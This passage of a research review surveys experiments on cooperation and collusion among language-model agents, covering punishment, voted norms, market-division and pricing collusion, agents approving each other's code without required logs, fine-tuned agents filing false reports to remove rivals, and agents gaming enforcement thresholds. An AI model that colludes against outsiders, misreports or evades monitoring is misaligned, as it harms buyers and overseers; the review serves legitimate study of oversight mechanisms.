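*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, lists such cascades among the ways groups of AI agents can fail. Another is failure of repair, when agents can't restore cooperation after it has broken down. The Trigger strategy is an extreme case, since it never forgives a defection, even an accidental one. The paper argues for better-designed sanctions rather than more punishment. Agents should be able to tell what a sanction was for and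 accept that whoever imposed it was entitled to do so. The sanction should also fit the offence and be reversible. The paper proposes testing whole institutions, including how agents regain good standing, across different models and tasks.

Existing experiments provide little evidence about cascades of retaliation because most make revenge difficult. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffle the agents' names. Teo hides the punisher's identity from the target, as do Ng and Shen. Teo accordingly found almost no link between being punished in one round and punishing in the next. The models seem wary of retaliation. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' most cooperative groups, agents mentioned avoiding it in 31 per cent of their explanations for punishing or rewarding. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, a Mixtral agent held back because punishing might start a cycle of retaliation.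 This caution limits cascades but also leaves free riders unpunished.

### A shared lake and a policy chosen by vote

Groups may be able to save on punishment by first agreeing on a norm. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, tested this with ten agents playing villagers who fish from a lake. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to that effort and to the number of fish left. The remaining fish then breed:

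new fish = *r* × fish left × (1 − fish left ÷ 300)

The lake produces the most new fish when it is half full, at 150 fish. In the "rich" setting, where the growth rate *r* is 0.6, those 150 fish produce 45 more, or 4.5 per villager. In the "harsh" setting, where *r* is 0.2, they produce 1.5 per villager. Every villager must eat a fixed amount each day. A run ends when no fish are left, when the first villager starves or after 50 rounds.

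Gupta and colleagues withheld these formulas so that the agents could not recall a textbook answer. In each round, an agent sets its effort and may pay to punish one other villager. It then proposes a policy in its own words, and the group votes on the proposals. Agents see one another's effort and earnings, so they can imitate the villagers who are doing best. The researchers started some groups with selfish maxims, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant, others with altruistic maxims, and others with a mixture. They tested seven models, with ten runs per condition.

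In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, longer than any other model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30, whatever maxims they started with. Smaller models tended to do better when they started out selfish, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved. In the harsh setting, the larger models lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while the smaller ones collapsed early either way. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so reasoning does not always undermine cooperation. Reasoning may help more here than in a public goods game, because an agent that empties the lake soon goes hungry.

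The winning policies changed as the fish stock declined. In one example, a DeepSeek-R1 group began by recommending full effort and cut this to 0.6 by round 10. A GPT-4o group took until round 30 to reach the same level.

Gupta and colleagues tested which component mattered by removing the vote, the information about successful villagers, or both, in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| What the agents had | Average survival in rounds |
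|---|---|
| Neither the vote nor imitation | 16.2 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| The vote only | 27.1 |
| The vote only, with a selfish start | 38.2 |

The vote accounted for most of the effect. Imitation added little, probably because the villagers who earn the most in the short run are often those who overfish. GPT-4o was an exception, lasting only 16.7 rounds with the vote alone, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

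Agents could punish each other in all these runs, so the runs cannot show whether punishment helped enforce the policy. Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only from groups of simple rule-following programs, and cooperation in those groups soon collapsed. But under their listed parameters, punishing did not reduce the punisher's own payoff, so these programs had no reason to leave it to others. The evidence for the vote is therefore much stronger than the evidence for punishment that does reduce the punisher's payoff.

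### Agents that always contribute

Some agents can also set a norm by example. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) placed "anchoring agents", simple programs that always contribute all their tokens, in groups of ten. The other members were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each contributed token returned 0.3 tokens to every agent, and agents carried their wealth from one round to the next. The researchers ran 108 sessions of ten rounds, varying the number of anchors, whether agents could see individual contributions, and whether they knew when the game would end.

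Without anchors, contributions began at about 55 per cent of wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and with two, contributions rose slightly. Making individual contributions public helped about as much as one anchor.

Hu and colleagues then moved each agent into a single round with nine strangers, and the agent kept only a summary of its beliefs from the first game. Having played with anchors made no significant difference overall. GPT-4.1 gave very few of its 10 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4, and Gemini still gave generously. GPT-4.1 gave about 2 tokens more if it had played with two anchors and public contributions, but no other experience had a lasting effect on it.

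The researchers conclude that the agents complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm of cooperation. But the test was rather severe, because it removed the anchors, most of the agent's memory and any future rounds at once. An agent that had learned to cooperate with partners it would meet again could reasonably stop in a one-off game. A second repeated game with new partners would have been a fairer test of transfer.

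Hu and colleagues also report that anchors made the other agents more pessimistic and more inclined to free-ride. With two anchors, agents underestimated their partners' contributions by 5 points more than agents without anchors, and gave 4 points less relative to what they expected. Arithmetic can explain much of this. If the eight ordinary agents each contribute 60 per cent and the two anchors 100 per cent, each ordinary agent's partners average 69 per cent. The ordinary agent then gives 9 points less than its partners' average without having changed its behaviour, and the two reported effects also add up to 9 points.

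### How far short games can be trusted

Games of this kind are a good way to test whether a particular rule changes what a particular model does, because researchers can change one line of a prompt, keep everything else the same and repeat the game easily. They are less informative about a model's lasting tendencies, because small changes to the set-up can greatly alter its behaviour. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their game as a story about a community project, free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69 to 46 per cent, although this was a single run.

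The number of past rounds an agent can see matters even more. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-120B without reasoning earned 1.43 when it could see one past round, 1.33 with five and 1.04 with 80. Testing it only with a short history would have made it look cooperative. Llama-3.3-70B earned 1.50 at all three lengths.

Models may also recognise the type of game without reasoning through the particular one they are playing. Teo found that Qwen agents gave more when the game had no fixed end, as theory recommends, but did not give less in the final round when the prompt identified it. Teo also summarises a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso, in which cooperation did collapse in the last round. A group that cooperates steadily over ten rounds could therefore be following a habit or waiting until the end to stop cooperating.

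Short games also omit selection. A norm that lasts 15 rounds among identical copies has not been tested against agents that earn more by breaking it.

### Refusing to trade with violators

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) adds selection. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna runs a hundred farms, each of which grows either hops or barley and needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer. Each farm then divides its beer between people, who play no active part, and its own expansion. In every round, 40 farms close, and farms that invest more in expansion fill more of the vacancies. Each farm is guided by a short list of principles, which its partner can read before agreeing to trade. The farms also revise their principles every round, with some random changes.

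This is harder than an ordinary social dilemma because the norm benefits outsiders, so even a group in which every farm shares grows more slowly than one in which none does. Chassang compared four sets of starting principles over 100 rounds, with ten runs of each.

| Starting principles | Beer brewed | Beer sent to people | Share sent | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send half to people | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
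| Also refuse partners who do not share | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |
| Relax these rules when sharing is rare | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% | 77% |

Refusing selfish partners helps, but second-order free-riding eventually undermines it. While every farm shares, there is no one to refuse, so a farm that drops the refusal rule loses nothing. Once enough farms drop it, selfish ones can find partners. The third set of principles prevents this by excluding farms that will trade with anyone. Chassang proves that, in a large population, farms with a strict version of this rule can drive out any small group of newcomers.

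However, strict farms cannot recover once their share of the population falls below two thirds. Suppose a fraction *p* of farms follows the strict rule, the rest are selfish, and each kind trades only with its own. A strict farm finds a partner with probability *p* and keeps half its beer to invest, so it invests *p* ÷ 2 on average. A selfish farm finds a partner with probability 1 − *p* and invests everything, so it invests 1 − *p* on average. The strict farms' share grows only if *p* ÷ 2 exceeds 1 − *p*, so *p* must be more than two thirds. Chassang shows that if random changes keep occurring, a large population spends nearly all its time in the selfish state.

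Under the fourth set, farms share less with uncommitted partners and trade more freely when the average share sent to people is low. This lets them survive as a minority and become strict again later. They sent people about a quarter more beer than the strict farms did, though sharing still declined over the 100 rounds. Part of the advantage may come from better information, because only these farms started with a rule for using the previous round's average.

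Although nobody pays a fee to punish by exclusion, the strict farms brewed 23 per cent less beer than farms that traded freely, because they turned away so many partners. Exclusion also requires agents to know a partner's true principles. Companies may not want to publish their agents' principles, and an agent may not follow the published list. Chassang suggests that agents could judge one another by their past choices instead.

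## Experiments on language-model agents: written rules with and without enforcement

Agents give something up when they punish each other or refuse to trade. A written rule takes less effort, because an operator only has to add it to every agent's instructions once. But agents may ignore the rule when they gain by breaking it, so several experiments compare a written rule with penalties that somebody actually imposes.

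### Dividing a market

In the main experiment in *Institutional AI*, language models run two firms that both make products A and B. Firm 1 can make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms can't talk to each other, but they see the record of recent rounds and keep notes for themselves.

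The experiment copies a market designed by Lin and colleagues, in which two firms can make the same two products, but each makes a different one more cheaply. Each product's price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the firms make of it. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and none of the other, each earns $1,800, and buyers pay $70 a unit instead of $63. A firm could then earn another $200 by also making 20 units of its rival's product, but the rival would earn $600 less. Dividing the market is therefore a social dilemma in which the firms' cooperation harms buyers.

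The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rule. In the second, a notice in their prompts prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production, and warned that their decisions might be monitored. In the third, a program outside the firms penalised them according to a public schedule.

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
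|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | A public notice, with no cost | Expires after a set time |
| **Fined** | Loses 35, 75 or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Two clean rounds earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level |
| **Suspended** | Must produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | Expires after a set time |

The program looks for four patterns in the firms' published output: both firms changing output in the same direction at once, both making nearly equal amounts of a product for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It applies fixed thresholds and uses no language model. It can take only the steps listed in the schedule, and it logs each one. Every round, each firm's prompt shows its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

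A penalty deters a self-interested firm if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. Dividing the market earns each firm about $356 more per round than competing. The lowest fine is $630 on an $1,800 profit, so it must be imposed in at least 56 per cent of rounds to deter firms, while a fine of the whole profit must be imposed in only 20 per cent.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Penalties |
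|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average severity, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Firms' total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including pairs of the same model. The prohibition had almost no effect on average, but its effect varied widely between pairings. Average severity fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did.

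The threat of penalties alone was rarely enough. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine of the 90 runs had none. The first penalty or warning typically took effect around round five.

Two features of the design may make the penalties look more effective than they were. The program punished firms for specialising, and the researchers measured collusion by how much the firms specialised. Firms could therefore have learned to spread their output without competing harder on price. Their lower profits suggest more competition, but the fines account for part of the drop. The firms that faced penalties also received fresh feedback every round, including advice to diversify. A fourth condition with the same feedback but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

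### Warnings and hidden penalties for pricing agents

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) separated enforcement from written rules by imposing penalties without explaining them. Pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds and were told to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions added that agents should not do anything that undermines profitability, and the other added that lower prices usually sell more. Neither version mentioned collusion.

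Garra scored the prices in the last 50 rounds on a scale where 0 is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. Each figure below is the average of seven runs.

| Intervention | Instructions to protect profitability | Instructions that lower prices sell more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Written warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
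| Extra seller with random prices | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning was a line in the prompt saying that an antitrust regulator might penalise sustained high prices, although no penalties followed. It reduced overcharging by more than half, but six of the seven pairs with the first instructions still charged more than the competitive price, compared with three of seven under the hidden penalty.

The hidden penalty works like a claim for damages that builds up over time:

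damages = 0.9 × previous damages + 0.15 × overcharge per unit × units sold

profit shown to the agent = actual profit − probability of detection × damages

If both agents charge the monopoly price, each earns about 33.8 a round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price. Once damages have built up, the penalty takes about 16.3 and leaves each agent with 17.4, less than it would earn by competing. Milder collusion is still more profitable than competing. At a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, the probability of detection is only 2 per cent, and each agent keeps about 25.8. On average, the agents ended up below even this level of collusion, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had noticed a regulator.

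Seven runs are too few to be confident that the penalty works better than the warning. The penalty also requires the regulator to know the competitive price, which is easy in a simulation with a known demand formula but hard in a real market.

The extra seller had the largest effect, even after Garra adjusted the scale for the lower prices that a third seller would bring anyway. But more sellers do not always help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long time horizons charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price, and that three charged 36 per cent more. The excess fell to 3 per cent only with five sellers. Garra's extra seller, by contrast, set its prices at random and ignored the other two sellers' prices, so they could not get it to collude.

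GPT-5-mini agents colluded more under the written prohibition on dividing markets, but Keppo and colleagues also found that agents using the same model responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. A rule against high prices may be easier to follow, because a seller can obey it by lowering its price. In the two-product market, even competing firms make more of whichever product is cheaper for them to produce, so it is harder to tell when specialising breaks the rule.

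### When penalties arrive late

Agents that are already in the habit of breaking a rule are harder to deter. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that check computer code and then approve or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to approve only after receiving its partner's complete log, but the messages are too short to hold one. Since each correct verdict earns 10 points, agents learn to approve work based on a summary. Cahyono waited until both agents in a pair had done so in two episodes, then began deducting 10 points for every such approval.

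| Episodes in which both agents broke the rule | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a notice naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |

The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect. Adding an explanation made a large difference to GPT-6-Luna and a small one to the other two models. But the penalty was weak because it only cancelled the 10 points for correctly approving sound work, so an agent that was sure of its partner's work had little to gain by rejecting it. The agents also had only four episodes to react, whereas Garra's agents had 300 rounds.

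Cahyono then told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faulty work for one agent in each pair to check. The agents approved it in only two of 135 cases, even though there was no penalty for doing so. They had been breaking a rule that they could follow only by rejecting everything, so an operator should check that a rule is workable before adding fines.

Training offers an alternative to outside enforcement. *PROVE* (2026) trained agents that verify each other's work, which cut their rate of collusion from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent with no detectable change in how often they completed their tasks. The effect held when an agent's partner had not received this training.

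### Rules found by search

Better-worded rules can improve results without any enforcement, at least in some games. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) put six copies of GPT-OSS-120B on a six-by-six grid for 40 turns. Three had to collect wood for a shelter, and three had to collect stone and gems for a market. Agents could carry resources, send messages, steal or attack, but saw only the squares around them. Every ten turns, the game eliminated whichever agent had delivered the least so far, so only two could survive to the end, and an agent could save itself by harming a rival.

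All six agents received the same "constitution", a short list of rules in plain language. Kumar and colleagues scored each one as follows, with a minimum of zero:

stability = 0.5 × share of the projects completed + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict

Since four agents are always eliminated, the highest possible score is 0.6.

| Constitution | Projects completed | Conflict | Actions spent on communication | Stability |
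|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, hoard and protect yourself | 26% | 100% | 10.2% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Found by search | 91% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The search imitated natural selection. A language model read the logs of each simulation, proposed changes to the rules and tested the new version in two further simulations. Three populations of ten constitutions each developed in parallel, and every five rounds the best fifth of each population moved to neighbouring populations. This helped the search escape dead ends, whereas one of the three attempts with a single population got stuck at a score of 0.255 with agents that talked too much.

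The winning constitution had seven rules in order of priority:

1. Deposit needed resources immediately.
2. Contribute enough to avoid elimination.
3. When carrying nothing, gather what the team needs.
4. Move towards whatever the team is shortest of.
5. Give any surplus to nearby teammates.
6. Broadcast a location only if it has at least two resources.
7. Do not attack unless attacked.

The search added the first of these late, in its 23rd round. Agents with the vague principles often announced their positions or plans while holding wood they could have delivered. A strict order of priority removed that choice and made each agent easier for its teammates to predict, so the agents had less need to talk.

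Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its constitution once, from a description of the game, while the evolutionary search could revise its rules after they failed. The comparison therefore does not show that evolutionary search produces better rules than a language model. Kumar and colleagues also tested the winning rules only in the game used to develop them, so the rules may not work in another game.

### Matching plans or resisting temptation

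An unenforced written rule more than doubled the score in the grid world, but another made no reliable difference in the divided market. These results are compatible because the rules served different purposes.

The stability score rose from 0.249 to 0.556 entirely because agents completed more of the projects, which depended on knowing what to do next. Two of six agents survived under every constitution except the adversarial one, so survival added the same 0.1 to each of those scores, and the vague principles had already eliminated conflict. Most of the winning rules also benefited the agent that followed them. For example, depositing wood at once advanced the team's project and raised the agent's own total, which protected it from elimination.

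In the divided market, each firm had to give up about $356 a round for the benefit of buyers who took no part in the game. Clearer wording might help a firm recognise a violation, but it would not make compliance more profitable. The divided market was thus closer to a prisoner's dilemma, whereas the grid world was closer to a stag hunt.

Language models respond to instructions as well as payoffs, however. The agents in the grid world stopped attacking when told to be harmless, even though an attack could save them from elimination. The adversarial constitution made the same model attack freely. Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents also responded to an instruction not to collude. A written rule can thus outweigh the incentive to break it in some models and games, but an operator can't count on it, especially when other people write the agents' instructions.

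### False reports

A platform that enforces its rules has to find the violations. The outside program in *Institutional AI* could read every firm's output, but misleading advertisements or harmful advice are harder to detect with a formula. Ye and Steinhardt instead let agents report one another, which also gave agents a way to get competitors removed.

The experiments used three settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds. In one, marketing agents posted advertisements and competed for the votes of 64 simulated users. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a shared lake, where the fish population would collapse if they caught too many. The rules came from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

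Half the agents in every simulation were bad. Some were models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. The others were prompted to win at any cost, and some versions of the prompt also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system.

The fine-tuned agents learned to file false reports on their own. Some marketing agents wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting another agent because it sold a similar product. When every report led to immediate removal, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot settings.

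At the lake, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to incentives. Removing a rival advertiser frees up votes whether or not the rival follows the rules, whereas removing an agent that overfishes protects everyone's future catch. Agents with aggressive prompts reported so indiscriminately that most of the fishers had been removed within three rounds.

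### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. Naive removes every reported agent. Checked first asks a small language model whether the accused broke a rule. Backfire does the same, but removes the reporter if the model rejects the report. RepVote and EscRepVote keep a reliability score for each reporter and use it to decide which reports are worth checking:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + penalty for false reports)

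Every agent starts with a reliability score of two thirds. When agents report a competitor, the mechanism adds up their scores and calls the checking model once the total reaches two thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a record of false reports needs others to report the same competitor.

Under RepVote, each false report adds 1 to the penalty. An agent can exploit this by mixing false reports with honest ones. Under EscRepVote, the first false report adds 3, the second 6 and the third 9, so each false report is harder to make up for than the last.

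| False reports so far | RepVote: reliability with no valid reports | RepVote: valid reports needed to return to 2/3 | EscRepVote: reliability with no valid reports | EscRepVote: valid reports needed to return to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

An agent that files 300 reports, honest ones first, can include 100 false ones under RepVote but only nine under EscRepVote without ever dropping below its starting score.

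The next table gives the results for fine-tuned bad agents on the scale described earlier, where a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Backfire also punishes honest reporters when the checking model wrongly rejects a true report. In the marketing setting with aggressive prompts, Backfire removed about the same share of rule-breakers as EscRepVote but about twice the share of compliant agents. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, and it usually needed less checking than Checked.

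### Who enforces, and who checks the judge

All these mechanisms need somebody with power over the agents. The program in *Institutional AI* could take a firm's profits, and Ye and Steinhardt's platform could exclude an agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists milder options, such as making an agent with a poor record less likely to be chosen for valuable transactions. It recommends heavier penalties when violations are repeated or the evidence is stronger. It also identifies agents' ability to change identities as an open problem. An owner that can relaunch an excluded agent under a new name loses little from exclusion, and under EscRepVote the new agent would start again with a reliability of two thirds.

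Fixed thresholds are easy to apply and audit, but agents can learn to stay just inside them. In the market-division experiment, a fined firm can start to regain good standing once the sum of the squared market shares for a product is at most 0.65. A split of 77 to 23 meets this test, although competing firms would split the product about 64 to 36. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that firms may game its thresholds.

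A language model can judge conduct that no formula captures, but it also makes mistakes. GPT-5-mini, the model used for Ye and Steinhardt's scores, missed 20 to 24 per cent of the agents that a stronger judge based on GPT-5.4 classed as guilty. Of the agents the stronger judge classed as innocent, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 3 per cent in marketing, 6 per cent in fishing and 18 per cent in the chatbot setting.

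The model that checked reports during the simulations was much smaller, with 0.6 billion parameters, because checking has to use little compute on a busy platform. It was shown the accused agent's actions but not that agent's private reasoning. It also read the reporter's explanation, which a dishonest agent could use to mislead it. Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that set out to deceive the checking model.

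Errors by the checking model also accumulate in the reliability scores. Suppose it wrongly rejects one in ten reports from an agent that is always honest. Under EscRepVote, the agent's reliability is still 0.67 after 20 reports, but it falls to 0.36 after 100 and keeps falling towards zero. The escalating penalty that stops liars from rebuilding their reputation eventually silences honest reporters too. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to matter much, but a platform that runs for months would need to let old rejections expire or allow reporters to appeal.

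## Training experiments: individual reward, summed reward and opponent shaping

Where nobody can penalise agents, a developer may want to train an agent to handle strangers before releasing it. Piche and colleagues trained language models for the same games using each agent's own reward, the sum of both agents' rewards, or opponent shaping.

### Bargaining over ten coins

The richest of their games, Trust-and-Split, lasts ten rounds. In each round, the game privately deals each agent rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1 point. Neither can tell which it is without learning the other's hand, so each sends one message in whatever words it likes. Both then claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to ten or less, both agents get what they claimed. Otherwise the game divides the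 coins in proportion:

coins received = 10 × own claim ÷ (own claim + partner's claim)

The game then reveals both hands and both claims, which exposes any lie before the next round.

The agents do best by telling the truth and leaving all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand. That agent gets 100 points and the other gets nothing, but each wins about half the rounds, so both average 50. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. An agent with the losing hand gains only 5 points by claiming all the coins, while its partner loses 50.

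The other two games were a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and a silent bargaining game in which two agents divide hats, books and balls and can both see the items' values. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers removed the game's name and called the moves A and B to keep the models from recalling a textbook answer.

### Individual reward

Training by reinforcement needs an estimate of how much better an action turned out than usual, which researchers call its advantage. Piche and colleagues ran several copies of each game with the same deals and compared them:

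advantage = points earned from this round on − average for the same agent in the other copies

If an agent earns 300 points in one copy and averages 270 in the others, its advantage is 30. The deals are identical, so the difference comes from what the agents did. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

When each agent played against itself and learned only from its own reward, every model turned greedy in every game, as the gradient argument for defection predicts. The models lost any cooperative habits they had picked up from human text and earlier training. They were small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with at most about 8 billion parameters. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them initially earned more than constant defectors but lost this advantage during training. In the bargaining games, the Qwen models cooperated for a while before turning greedy,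 and the Llama and Gemma models became greedy without ever cooperating much.

The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split usually told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins. A developer that tested them only for honesty would have missed the problem.

### Summed reward

Summed reward solved the game as long as both agents had it. The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

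| Training | With its own kind | Against greedy agents | What the greedy agents earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Opponent shaping | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

An agent that gives up the coins when it has the losing hand and claims them all otherwise should still earn 25 against a greedy partner. The summed-reward agents earned only 17.5, so they probably also sometimes misjudged which player valued the coins more.

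More practice against greedy partners would not necessarily have helped. If the partner always claims everything, an agent with the losing hand earns the pair 100 points by claiming nothing, but only 55 by claiming ten coins. Yielding is therefore the right choice under summed reward, even though the partner never yields in return.

Small neural networks show the same weakness. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained agents on summed reward in a similar bargaining game, and selfishly trained agents exploited them. The researchers also tested groups of five in an apple orchard with two added agents that overharvested. They scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a heavily trained selfish agent gets 1. Groups trained on summed reward scored 0.39, while groups trained on individual reward, with no coordination mechanism, scored 0.94.

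### Opponent shaping begins with LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with a method known as LOLA. Unlike a naive learner, a LOLA agent allows for its partner's next learning step. When each agent adjusts a single probability, the LOLA agent follows this slope:

own slope + η × (own gain if the partner shifts) × (effect of one's own shift on the partner's slope)

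Here η is the size of the partner's learning step. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8, if both agents play Trigger with probability 0.2 and otherwise always defect, the slope towards Trigger is 4 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, so two naive learners end up defecting. But an agent would gain 2.8 points per unit increase in its partner's probability of playing Trigger, and the partner's slope rises by 4 per unit increase in the agent's own probability. If η is 0.1, the extra term is 0.1 × 2.8 × 4 = 1.12, which raises the total slope to 0.92. Two LOLA agents would therefore move towards cooperation from the same starting point.

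LOLA's extra term is zero in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma because the partner's slope is −1 whatever the agent does, so the agent cannot influence how the partner learns. LOLA relies on the possibilities that repeated play creates and therefore cannot replace repetition.

Foerster and colleagues tested it on simple agents that based each move on the previous round. The following results are per round, converted to the payoffs used above, where mutual cooperation gives 2 and mutual defection gives 1.

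| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner earns | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| LOLA agent earns | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An owner does better with LOLA whichever method the partner uses, so self-interested owners have a reason to adopt it. In a separate set of 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for naive pairs. The rate for LOLA pairs fell to 66 per cent when the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games.

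LOLA has drawbacks that kept it out of larger systems. It needs the partner's weights or a good estimate of them. In a grid game where agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own when they knew each other's weights, and about 60 per cent when they had to infer them. Each agent also treats its partner as a naive learner, which is wrong when the partner is using LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped itself. Finally, as Piche and colleagues note, the computing required grows with the square of the number of weights, which rules LOLA out for language models.

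### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues developed Advantage Alignment, a method that needs much less computation. Like *LOQA* (2024), which it builds on, it assumes that a partner chooses an action more often when it expects more reward from doing so. An agent can therefore influence its partner through how it responds to each of the partner's actions. The agent should return help, so that the partner gets more reward for helping, and respond to harm in a way that keeps the partner from gaining by it.

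The method does this by changing the credit that training gives to each of the agent's actions:

credit = own advantage now + β × γ × (sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now)

The number β sets the strength of the effect, and γ, which is slightly below 1, makes older rounds count for less in the sum. The sign of the added term depends on how well the agent has been doing and how its action affects the partner.

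| The agent's recent results | Actions that help the partner | Actions that hurt the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than usual | Become more likely | Become less likely |
| Worse than usual | Become less likely | Become more likely |

The agent learns to help its partner after doing well and to withhold help after doing badly. Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and cooperating now lowers the agent's own advantage by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the credit for cooperating is −1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2) × 2 = 2.24, and training makes cooperation more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −4.24 and training makes cooperation less likely. Over many games, this produces a strategy close to tit-for-tat without anyone programming it.

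Ordinary training already calculates every quantity in the formula, so the method doesn't need to simulate the partner's next update. Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, LOLA has an extra term of the same form. They also prove that Advantage Alignment leaves agents at any Nash equilibrium they have already reached. This keeps cooperation stable, but it also means the added term doesn't move agents out of mutual defection once they have settled into it.

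The method can handle more than two agents. In the orchard with two overharvesters, Duque and colleagues' best agent scored 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternatives, though they picked it from ten training runs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, which multiplies the agent's own past advantages by the sum of everyone else's current advantages. The formula therefore does not distinguish between agents that helped and agents that harmed. After a bad round, it discourages the agent from helping anyone, much as a contributor to a public good cannot withhold its contribution from the free rider alone.

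### Advantage Alignment in language models

Piche and colleagues applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B, with eight training runs per game. The model played its current self half the time and an earlier version the other half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost little more than the first round to constant defectors. In one game of Trust-and-Split, an agent responded to a greedy claim by making one itself, then went back to sharing once its partner did. Instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the bargaining games, where it is harder to tell what counts as cooperating.

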